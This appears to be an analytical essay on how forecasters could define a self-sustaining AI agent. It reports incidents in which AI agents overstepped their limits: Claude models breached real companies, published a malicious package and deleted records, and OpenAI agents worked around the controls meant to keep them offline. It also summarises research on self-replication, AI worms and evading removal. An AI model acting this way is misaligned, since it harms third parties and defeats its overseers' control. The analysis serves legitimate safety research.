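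After the lockout, some agents noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked and decided to wait in case access came back. An agent in a test can wait because the test's owner is paying for the time, but a self-sustaining agent that has lost its server has to find another before its money runs out.

### The four Claude incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which the company's Claude models got into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The four cases comprise seven runs, and in each run a single agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

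The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that fifteen outside systems installed, then used what it gained to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise, and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran the episode from intermediate points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

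Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and tried to buy one by finding cryptocurrency and using payment credentials. This failed, and it found a free email service instead. It would have spent the money on the exercise, not on keeping itself running. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done.

These cases show more clearly than the Hugging Face attack why autonomous action during a test is not self-sustaining operation. At Hugging Face, defenders and some unknown process cut the agents off, so the agents could conceivably have gone further. Anthropic found its incidents only later, by searching old transcripts, and the earliest, from January, did not come to light until August. Apparently nobody intervened at the time, and the agents still stopped when their runs ended.

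The incidents also differ in how the agents got onto the internet. OpenAI's agents worked around the controls meant to keep them off it, while Claude got access by accident in the four cases. The British testers had given Mythos 5 access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A question that required an agent to break out would therefore treat the three differently, even though all led to unauthorised actions against real people or companies.

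IST rates the OpenAI incident, three of the Claude cases and the British one together at Level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of lost control. An incident reaches that level when it moves from a test environment to real systems and shows several warning signs at once. Level 2 does not require an agent to survive without its developer, so a rating of 2 out of 5 does not mean that an agent is two-fifths of the way to sustaining itself.

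The number of incidents is also not much help in forecasting a self-sustaining agent. By May 2026, METR had catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours. A hard task and a poorly contained test environment are enough for an agent to overstep, but they don't keep it running after the test ends.

### Does a deliberate release count?

The Lisbon agent has never escaped. Some people would still count it, on the grounds that the danger does not depend on how an agent came to be in the wild. A server company would have the same work to do to remove it whether or not it had escaped, and if it turned to fraud, its victims would lose just as much. METR took this view in 2023 when it left escape out of its definition of ARA.

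A practical argument for also counting releases is that a question limited to escapes would exclude every agent built on an open-weight model, since these agents have no confinement to escape from.

The opposing view is that only escape shows loss of control. If an agent supports itself because its owner asked it to, we learn that someone wanted such an agent and that models are now good enough to run one, but not whether AI developers can contain their systems, which is what many people want a question like this to measure. Some experts would set an even higher bar, and a freelancing program in Lisbon would fall far short of it. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that even the Hugging Face agents had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The expert quoted by Loughborough University likewise blamed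 the people who had relaxed the controls and underestimated the model.

The security writer Schneier (2026) offers some support to both sides in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*. Schneier distinguishes hacking by people who use AI from hacking by AI systems on their own, and considers both more important than attacks on AI systems. But Schneier calls hacking by AI systems on their own the weirdest of the three and potentially the most destabilising.

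The choice makes a large difference to the forecast. If $N$ people each release an agent, and each agent has an independent chance $p$ of becoming self-sustaining, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If a thousand independent attempts to release a self-sustaining agent each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. The true figure would probably be lower, because most real attempts would use the same few models and hosting companies and would fail for the same reasons. Still, many people can try to release an agent, whereas only a few developers have frontier models (the most capable ones) that could escape.

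Better training might also delay escapes but have little effect on releases. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But a model that is less willing to attack strangers may be just as willing to earn money from ordinary work such as captioning photos.

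The main difficulty with counting only escapes is that the resolver has to reconstruct how the agent got loose, and perhaps what it was trying to do. Anthropic had to revise its explanation of Claude's attacks on real targets even though it had the full transcripts. In July it said that Claude seemed to have attacked them because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) relied on public data alone to examine other OpenAI agents, which had probed Australian government websites. It found that the agents seemed to have been set to research public health and other statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. A resolver working from news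 reports will more often have only public data than full transcripts.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how an agent was launched with whether anyone can still control it. A developer might shut down an escaped agent within a day, while a hobbyist who releases one deliberately might later be unable to stop it for years. Deliberate releases should count in a question about the first self-sustaining agent, because the definition concerns how an agent keeps running, not how it started. People who care mainly about containment would be better served by a second question on whether the agent escaped from its developer. Those who care about control could add a condition that somebody with the authority to stop the agent has tried and failed. The Lisbon agent would not meet that condition just because its programmer had lost interest in it, but it would if the programmer tried to shut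 it down, found the passwords changed, and could not get the server company to help.

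## Funding: when an agent pays its own way

An agent can work without human help and still depend on money a sponsor gave it at the start. To find out whether it pays its own way, a resolver needs its accounts for a stated period.

### An account that a resolver could check

The break-even condition becomes a simple sum once actual payments replace expected ones:

$$\text{surplus} = \text{income} - (\text{model use} + \text{servers} + \text{fees and other purchases})$$

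An agent is self-funding over the period if its surplus is zero or more. Money from the people who launched it does not count as income, no matter when they provide it, and gifts from anyone else are recorded separately. Costs that a sponsor pays directly still count as the agent's costs, because paying its model bill supports it as much as sending it cash.

Here are the Lisbon agent's first two months, assuming it earns $3 a day for three weeks and $9 a day after that, and spends 50 cents a day on fees and failed attempts.

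| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | $144 | $270 |
| Model use | $180 | $180 |
| Server | $60 | $60 |
| Fees and failed attempts | $15 | $15 |
| **Surplus** | **−$111** | **$15** |
| Gifts from strangers | $0 | $0 |
| Money from the programmer | $200 | $0 |
| Wallet at the end | $89 | $104 |

The agent fails in the first month, when it loses money, and passes in the second, when it makes a profit. The wallet balance is a poor guide to either result, since the wallet still holds $89 after the first month and only about half of what the programmer put in after the second.

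Free labour can also hide a loss. If the programmer comes back on four Sundays to solve puzzles that a freelancer would solve for $5 each, the help is worth $20, and the second month's surplus of $15 becomes a loss of $5. Qu and colleagues describe agents that would give their developer part of their surplus, as a kind of tax. A resolver should not count these payments as a cost, or an agent that supports its owner will look unable to support itself.

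For an agent that is losing money, the same figures give its runway:

$$\text{runway in days} = \frac{\text{balance}}{\text{daily costs} - \text{daily income}}$$

Including the 50 cents of fees reduces the Lisbon agent's original 40 days to 36. The formula applies only when costs exceed income, and it assumes that both stay constant.

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running agents on blockchains, describes self-sustenance more loosely, as agents "paying for their own operational costs without human intervention". These costs include renting computers, using models and hiring other agents. The description is meant for agents with revenue, but it would also fit one that pays its bills out of a large gift.

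### A wallet that gained $1.11

In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet and the job of paying for itself. The wallet held 21.50 USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. After about a month it held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had made $1.11. The server cost the developer an estimated $10 a day.

The developer described the agent as roughly 125 times short of its costs. Those figures imply a much bigger gap:

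$$\frac{30 \times \$10}{\$1.11} \approx 270$$

A ratio of 125 would require a server bill of about $139, or fourteen days at $10 a day, so the developer may have had a shorter period in mind. The true ratio may be higher than 270, since the $10 may not cover the model. If the agent had paid for the server from its own wallet, its starting money would have run out in just over two days.

The agent seems to have been competent. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are advertised tasks with a cash reward, and had none rejected. It came first twice, once against 128 people. But it never sold anything directly to a customer. The developer then looked for customers in the registry of x402, a network through which agents can pay one another, and found 15,155 listings that together made about $32,000 in sales over thirty days. One gift card service accounted for 68% of that. The remaining listings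 made about 68 cents each on average, and the median listing made two cents, far less than the $255 a month the Lisbon agent needs.

One agent run by one person isn't enough evidence that agents in general can't cover their own costs. But if the customer count is roughly right, a more capable model would not have helped much, because there was hardly any money to be made in that market.

The developer was also asking donors for $8,000 to continue the project. If that money had gone into the wallet, it would have covered 800 days of server costs, and anyone looking only at the balance would have thought the agent was a great success.

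### What agents and their owners report

*I gave my AI agent $50* (2026), a post on the forum Indie Hackers, describes an agent called Earendel that had to earn $750 to buy its own computer. Within a week it had taken in $880.30 from 26 sales of prompt packs, collections of ready-made instructions for AI models.

Earendel wrote and designed the packs and built the website. Its owner solved the anti-bot puzzles, uploaded files, approved posts and set up the software. The owner also wrote a Reddit post that drew more than 200,000 views, which was probably worth more than anything else either of them did that week. The post doesn't include the cost of the model, so nobody can work out whether there was a surplus.

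Much of the $880 was also more than buyers had to pay. One pack was free and the other had a minimum price of $12. If all 26 buyers had paid $12, the total would have been $312, so at least $568 was voluntary. The owner concluded that people "were voting for the experiment, not just buying a PDF." Earendel's week shows that a good story about an agent can raise money once, but not whether the agent could have covered its costs in a second week, or without its owner.

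In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife, a self-described AI agent, reports much worse results. Its only income was $50 for building a bot in its second week. Two publishing sites then shut its accounts, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids.

The spending figure is exactly $30 a day for 79 days, which suggests that it is the agent's allowance rather than a measured cost. The post does not say who supplied that allowance, but the agent's survival depended more on that person's willingness to keep paying than on any balance. Outsiders cannot check from the post whether an agent wrote it or whether the sums are right, and the author ends by asking for money, which is a reason to stress the agent's poverty. Even if the post is accurate, this agent spent much of its time on essays about AI identity, so its failure is weak evidence about how an agent that looked for better-paid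 work would do.

In July 2026 an agent on iLands emailed the philosopher Toby Ord. It claimed 49 days of runway in the subject line but 31 in the body. The 31 matches its reported balance of 5,163 tokens and spending of about 168 a day. These can hardly be the tokens in which companies normally bill for model use, because the email alone is about 168 of those. They are presumably a unit that iLands sets, in which case the platform decides how long its agents last. The agent had earned nothing since its launch twelve days earlier, so both runway figures only estimate how long the tokens it was given would last.

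The introduction to Rau1CS's copy of *Automaton*, a program built to fund itself and associated with the hosting service Conway Cloud, calls it the first AI that can "earn its own existence" and replicate without a human. This is a claim about capability, and no financial accounts accompany it. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes as an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and paid for its own computing in USDC. An agent can pay its bills for that long, about ten days, with money it was given at the start, so a forecaster would want to know how much it had earned.

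### Businesses that agents run

Better evidence comes from companies that give agents real money and publish the results. Qu and colleagues complain that tests of agents rarely measure income and costs together, and most of these company trials don't measure them together either.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $360 of their own money. Bottleneck Labs paid a further $2,800 for their model use, so the agents' bank balances show only about a ninth of the loss.

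The seven agents had no revenue, although a careless resolver might have credited them with some. One agent paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly left out. Two agents invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work nobody had ordered, and the company cancelled all the invoices. Income should count only when a customer has paid and has had time to request a refund.

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, ran a newer and larger trial called *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three of the strongest models available, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses. All fifteen lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503 and totalling $2,742. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the businesses launched on 30 November with $1,000 each and made twelve sales in total, worth $825.91.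 Together they must have spent about $3,568, or more than four dollars for every dollar of sales, not counting the cost of running the models.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It sold nothing, advertised little and turned paying customers away. Doing almost nothing makes an agent's money last longer, but it can never make the agent self-funding.

Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to a working business. It made eleven of the twelve sales, taking in $697.91 and spending about $1,711. Only 1.7% of people who clicked its ads bought anything, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for human-run businesses. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in roughly $1,640, about $70 short of breaking even before model costs. This estimate assumes that extra orders cost nothing to fill, and eleven sales are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, the gap is far smaller than the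 factor of 270 in Poland.

Andon Labs' longer experiments have not done well either, though early reports of its Stockholm café differed widely. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reported on 12 May that the agent, Mona, had made $5,700 in sales since mid-April and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published three days later, judged the café on its first two weeks.

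At the pace Landymore described, the rest of the budget would have lasted about nine days, but the café was still open in November. Either one-off costs had inflated the early spending, as staff at Andon Labs hoped, or somebody put in more money, and a resolver would need to know which. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the model bill alone was at least as large as the café's sales, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The café also had to pay for wages and ingredients.

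The company's San Francisco shop receives more support. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* describes a $100,000 budget for the agent, Luna, and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which Andon Labs has committed to pay. The lease totals $270,000, so most of the support is outside Luna's budget. Luna had lost about $13,000 and estimated that the shop needed $500 a day to break even. In *On Running a Real Business*, written thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna reported growing revenue but acknowledged that novelty brings people in only once. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

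These businesses are good evidence about autonomy. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents now hire staff and manage supply chains with no human making the decisions. But autonomy doesn't show that an agent pays its own way, since someone else can fund a business in which the agent makes every decision.

Simulated results look better than any of this. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models run an imaginary vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of $15,514.70. Its successor failed to sell anything to real people in 77 hours. The tests differ in length and line of business, so the comparison is rough, but a forecaster should give the simulated profits little weight.

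Real customers may also work for the agent's sponsor. At the shop that Anthropic set up in its own office, employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. If they had overpaid instead, the shop might have looked self-funding even though its money came from the developer's own staff. Criteria should exclude purchases by anyone who works for the sponsor.

### Theft, gifts and speculation

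An agent that steals its computing power should count as self-sustaining. Its victims are arguably paying its way, but they differ from sponsors because they have not agreed to help and would normally stop if they found out. The definition of a self-sustaining agent covers obtaining computing power as well as money, and an agent that lives by theft is at least as worrying as one that earns money by captioning photos.

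However, the resolver should remove only the costs that theft covers. If the Lisbon agent stole its server, it would save $2 a day but still owe $6 a day for the model. To avoid paying for the model, an agent would have to run its own weights on stolen hardware or charge its model use to someone else's account.

If theft counts as funding, a worm could easily pass the funding test within an hour of its release. Whether it qualifies then depends mainly on the minimum period in the criteria.

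Gifts are harder to classify. One reason to exclude them is that people in 2026 have mostly given money to agents out of curiosity, which fades. An agent that survives on gifts has also not shown that it can do anything people would pay for. But Qu and colleagues require only that an agent have no *fixed* human sponsor. An agent supported by gifts from a changing group of strangers would meet that requirement, since no single donor could stop it by losing interest.

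The second view fits the definition better, provided that the agent could lose its largest donor and still cover its costs. Suppose the Lisbon agent had no customers and eighty strangers each sent it $4 a month. It would receive $320, and if one of them stopped, the remaining $316 would still cover its costs of $255. If one admirer sent $240 and twenty others sent $4 each, the agent would fail this test, because it would have only $80 without the admirer, who is in effect its sponsor. A question meant to measure whether agents can do useful work should ignore gifts, which is one reason to record them separately.

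Many agents with their own wallets have been funded by speculation. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects rely on a single source of money, typically issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy because it is funny or fashionable. If an agent holds a million of its own coins at a quoted price of five cents, it has $50,000 on paper, but the price might collapse as soon as the agent tried to sell. Only money from completed sales can pay for a server, and even that is closer to a gift or an investment than to earnings, since the agent has provided nothing except the coin. It therefore belongs on the gift line, and the same test of losing the largest buyer should apply.

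Profits from trading other people's assets are real income, but they may be luck, which is why the $10,000 market excludes them. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $200 has a one-in-ten chance of reaching $2,000 before going broke. If a thousand people each gave an agent $200 and told it to gamble this way, about a hundred agents would end up with enough to pay the Lisbon agent's costs for almost eight months, without any skill. But excluding trading profits would also rule out an agent that was good at trading, and human traders can be self-supporting. It would be better to count trading profits and require a long enough period that luck is unlikely to explain them.

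### Cheap and free model use

Model use is usually an agent's largest expense, and someone else often covers part of it. *Migrating a Production Agent to GPT-5.5* (MoneyMachine, 2026) describes an agent that ran every thirty minutes to direct other agents in building products. Until April it used a model included in a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Its accounts could have shown no model costs, even though a person normally pays for the subscription.

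The question could require an agent to cover the true cost of its computing instead of the price it is charged, but no resolver could find out that cost. AI Founders (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold and that the company still spent more than it earned. If model companies sell at a loss, their investors are in a sense subsidising every customer, including ordinary businesses that nobody would call sponsored.

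The practical rule is to charge the agent the public price for what it used, minus any discount open to all customers. A free allowance from the owner, or from a platform that wants its agents to survive, should count as a gift. This rule will matter less if companies keep replacing flat-rate subscriptions with metered allowances, as AI Founders described, because owners will see a bill for each agent they run.

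Falling token prices may not solve the funding problem. In *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled*, Stan (2026) reports that companies' spending rose while token prices collapsed. If both figures describe the same customers, they were using about 150 times as many tokens. An agent competing for work may also have to use more tokens per job, because its rivals can afford to do so too. Qu and colleagues cite one system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. If it never stopped, it would cost about $24 a day, almost three times the Lisbon agent's whole budget.

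### Whether one profitable month is enough

Suppose the Lisbon agent does jobs worth $45 each, which arrive at random. It costs $8 a day to run, before fees, so it needs six jobs in thirty days to make a profit. If it averages only four a month, it loses $2 a day and will eventually run out of money. Yet it has about a 21% chance of getting six or more jobs in any month, and a 77% chance of at least one such month in its first six. A question that accepts any single profitable month would therefore probably resolve YES for an agent that is losing money overall, and almost certainly would if hundreds of people were running similar agents.

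Over the full 180 days, the same agent would need 32 jobs and would get 24 on average. Its chance of passing by luck falls to about 7%, which is still not negligible with hundreds of agents, so the criteria should exclude the largest single receipt as well. That would also prevent an agent from passing because of one lucky trade or one theft of somebody's savings.

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent need not be profitable all the time, since earning during some periods can be enough. They are right that an agent can survive this way. A business like Santa Picked Up, one of Claude Fable's, might earn its whole year's income in December and cover its costs from savings until the next. A rule requiring a surplus every month would wrongly exclude it. A six-month total would be fairer but could still miss a business that earns only at Christmas, so a question meant to include seasonal work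 needs a full year of accounts.

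## Persistence: how long, how many copies, and against what resistance

An agent with a year of financial accounts has also shown that it can run for a year. An agent that steals its computing power may have no accounts, so a forecasting question needs criteria that measure persistence directly. These can include how long the agent survives, how many copies are running, or whether it is still running after someone has tried to remove it. An agent can easily meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

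### Time, copies and removal

Criteria for survival time need to define what counts as an interruption. The Lisbon agent went offline for up to an hour when it lost its first server. A rule requiring unbroken operation would exclude it, and most commercial websites would also fail such a rule, so it makes sense to allow gaps of a few days. The criteria also need to define what counts as the same agent. After the move, the Lisbon agent was strictly speaking a copy, and a later copy might rewrite half its own instructions. A workable rule is to time the whole lineage, as long as each new copy was made by an earlier one and not by a person.

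One spare copy can greatly extend an agent's survival. Suppose a hosting company has a 1% chance of closing a given server on any day. An agent with one server and no backup copy has about a 3% chance of lasting a year. If it keeps copies on two servers at unrelated companies and replaces a lost server within a day, it fails only if both servers close on the same day, and its chance of lasting the year rises to about 96%. The second server would help much less if both copies depended on the same wallet or the same account with a model company.

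The number of copies can grow very quickly. A population that starts with one copy and doubles every $d$ days reaches $N$ copies after

$$t = d \times \log_2 N$$

A population that starts with one copy and doubles every three days would reach fifty, the number in the Metaculus question on self-replication, after about 5.6 doublings, or 17 days. It would take about six days if the population doubled daily and forty if it doubled weekly. These figures assume that nobody removes any copies and that there are always more machines to copy to.

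To include removals, let $b$ be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and $r$ the rate at which defenders remove each one. Starting from one copy, the average population after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = e^{(b-r)t}$$

A three-day doubling time without removals means that $b$ is about 0.23.

| Removals per copy per day | Average population | Time from one copy to fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles every 3 days | 17 days |
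| 0.1 | Doubles every 5.3 days | 30 days |
| 0.2 | Doubles every 22 days | 126 days |
| 0.3 | Halves every 10 days | The average never gets there |

Even when copying outpaces removal, a population can die out early by chance. At 0.1 removals per day, a population that starts from a single copy has a 43% chance of dying out, mostly because defenders may remove the first copy before it has made another. Releasing ten copies at once cuts that chance to about one in 4,000.

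If nobody notices the agent until day 17, when it has fifty copies, and defenders then start removing copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per day, the population falls on average to a single copy about 57 days later. This agent reached fifty copies and ran for more than ten weeks, so it would pass a test based on either copy count or duration, but it could not withstand an attempt to remove it. The Lisbon agent survived the closure of one of its servers, although it never had more than two.

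A resolver who counts copies also has to check that they are copies of an agent. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model had conflicting instructions for rewriting the same software and attacked one another with self-replicating programs. Such a program can spread without any AI model inside it, so its copies would be ordinary malware, even though an agent wrote it.

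Survival after a removal attempt is the best evidence that an agent is hard to stop, but attempts range from a single complaint to a hosting company to the 2021 operation against Emotet, a large malware network, in which police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests. Emotet was spreading again within a year, but people had presumably rebuilt it, so its return does not show that software can survive such an operation unaided. A question about agents should require that at least one copy kept running, or restarted without human help, for a stated period after the attempt.

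A rule that requires a removal attempt would exclude an agent that ran unnoticed for ten years. A reasonable compromise would be to require that an agent run for six months and involuntarily lose at least one server during that time. Hosting companies close suspicious accounts often enough that most long-lived agents would lose a server this way, and the Lisbon agent has already met the server-loss requirement.

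### Weight-carrying and scaffold-only replicators

How hard an agent is to remove depends largely on what it needs on each new machine. A weight-carrying replicator needs a copy of the model's weights, the software to run them, and its own scaffold. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model are about 54 gigabytes and would take 12 hours to upload over a home connection at 10 megabits per second. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan, and uploading a model of that size would take about three months. The new machine also needs enough memory and processing power to run the model at a useful speed.

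A scaffold-only replicator has far less data to copy. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the program. The same home connection could upload those files in 0.04 seconds. Some writers call these agents "personality self-replicators" because the files hold little more than the agent's character, goals and memories. The new copy can run on almost any rented server because the model runs elsewhere.

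Replication is technically much easier for an agent that copies only its scaffold, because it doesn't have to steal weights, find a powerful computer or install a model on unfamiliar hardware. It can also use the best commercial model on the market, whereas a replicator that carries its own weights usually has to use an open-weight model. But a scaffold-only replicator has to keep its accounts open and keep paying for model use, so it needs a steadier income.

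An agent that relies on a company's model is also easier to cut off, because the company can close its account. If a thousand copies share that account, they all stop at once. The removal rates in the table above assume that copies disappear one by one, so they would badly overstate such a population's chances of survival. But the company has to find the agent first. Model companies together process tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) every day, and an agent that spends $6 a day looks much like any other small customer.

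No model company can switch off a self-replicating agent that carries its own weights to each new machine. Defenders have to find each infected machine and either clean it or cut it off from the network. If the agent instead downloads its weights for every copy, the website that hosts them could block the downloads, though popular open-weight models are available from many places.

An agent can also combine the two kinds. A scaffold-only agent that loses its account might switch to another company's model, or rent a larger machine and run an open-weight model there. An agent that could do both would normally be easy to copy, and losing an account would be unlikely to stop it. A forecasting question that requires every copy to carry weights would exclude this agent most of the time.

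### Separate skills and complete copies

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, tests the skills needed for replication separately, using 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a secured system, copying a model onto new computers, and staying there for a long time. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to get through identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

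A pass meant more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If a model has a chance $p$ on each independent try, then

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10} > 0.5 \quad \text{when} \quad p > 6.7\%$$

so a model could pass while failing more than nine times out of ten. That may be good enough for writing a program, which an agent can attempt all night. It is no use for an identity check that locks the account after the third failure.

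AISI reported in a related account that the seven models it covered did well at obtaining computing power but badly at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. It also warned that a model able to do each step might still fail at the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now many generations old, so the scores are little guide to current models, but the warning still applies.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested complete copies instead. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* reports that in their first experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made a running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and a Qwen model with 72 billion did so in 90%. In 2025 the group tested 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves without human help.

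In the Fudan tests, the agents already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they only had to move the files and start the program. The usual objection is that this was little more than copying files. That objection is fair if the worry is a worm that breaks into other people's computers, but it is weaker for an agent that pays for its own server, because a hosting company gives every customer access to the server they rent. The Lisbon agent never had to break into anything, and the Fudan tests resemble its situation more closely than the later hacking experiments do. The tests did not cover how such an agent would find and pay for the server.

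### From 6% to 81%

The first published test to combine breaking into a machine with copying a whole model came from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine and a website on another. Each target had one simple, deliberate flaw and no defences. They gave the agent a single instruction to break in and install a working model on the target, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

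Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. One expert Live Science interviewed considered this trend the new part of the study. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so current success rates are probably higher.

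Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them the weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to install instead of copying themselves. The 81% is therefore Opus 4.6's success rate at installing a different, weaker model. Any later copies would be made by that Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. The best result for true self-copying was 33%, from the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B.

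All of these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but a forecast should also account for refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its score from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40 runs.

Most failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target in 64% of runs, but it found the model files to copy in only 26% and ended with a working model in 19%. A replicator that copies only its scaffold could skip the steps at which most of these runs failed. These results are the best experimental support for the view that such agents need less capability, though Air and colleagues did not test one.

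They also wanted to know whether a copy could make another copy. In a series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, against different targets. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three stages. For a population to grow, each copy has to produce more than one further copy on average:

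$$k \times p > 1$$

where $k$ is the number of targets each copy attacks and $p$ is its chance of success. At 9%, each copy would need to attack at least twelve targets. That is not many by the standards of malware, but every failure is also a chance for someone to notice.

In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. At that pace, a population doubling without failures would reach fifty copies in about five hours, so speed is unlikely to limit such an agent. But the researchers had supplied all four servers, each with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), and had arranged for the next target always to appear at the same address. In the wild, the agent would have had to find such machines and a way into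 them.

### A week on a vulnerable network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and smart devices. They ran the experiment fifteen times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Some lines of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three security flaws that became public after its model's training data ended.

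If each run started from one machine, the worm doubled about every 1.6 days on average. It could not have kept growing at that rate for long, since it had already reached most of the network.

The worm ran an open-weight model on the machines it took over, so it needed no account with a model company. Machines with suitable GPUs could run the model for copies on other machines, which extended the worm's reach. The worm is therefore a mixture of the two kinds of replicator. Some copies would depend on a model hosted elsewhere, as a scaffold-only replicator does, but the host would be another victim's machine. The number of copies is also a poor guide to how hard the worm is to remove, because cleaning one machine with a GPU might stop several copies at once.

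Guan and colleagues concluded that self-sustaining AI threats "are no longer theoretical", and Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 467* that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here". Both are right in the sense that the worm took the computing power it needed, so it would pass a funding test that counts stolen resources. But every machine belonged to the experiment, the network was vulnerable by design, and each run had a fixed end.

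CleverHans, the Toronto group's research blog, explains that patching one flaw stops a traditional worm but not this one, because it looks for others. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists patching among the defences that still work, along with dividing up the network, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines. Patching helps when a company fixes most of its flaws, because the worm then has few ways to spread. The removal rate will therefore depend less on a single emergency patch and more on how well thousands of separate organisations maintain their computers.

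### Small models on cheap devices

Machines with powerful GPUs are expensive, and their owners tend to monitor them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman 2026), which Anthropic published in October, examines whether an agent could replicate on smart ovens, Android TV boxes and similar devices instead. These devices are cheap, numerous and often insecure, and a replicator running on them would have no central point to switch off.

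In a test of whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware, one with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device. Nolan adds that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This improvement did not require more capable models. A population in the wild might improve in the same way if the notes were accurate and survived with the copies.

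Zhou and Freeman also split a larger model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token step, perhaps a short plan and a few commands, takes 21 minutes, and a full day yields about 34,000 tokens. An agent running at that speed could still copy itself every few days, but it would be far too slow for work with a deadline.

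In this arrangement, fifteen boxes together run one agent, so a question that counts devices would overstate the number of copies. Fifty infected boxes would hold only three complete copies. If one box in a group went offline, the agent might stop until it found a replacement.

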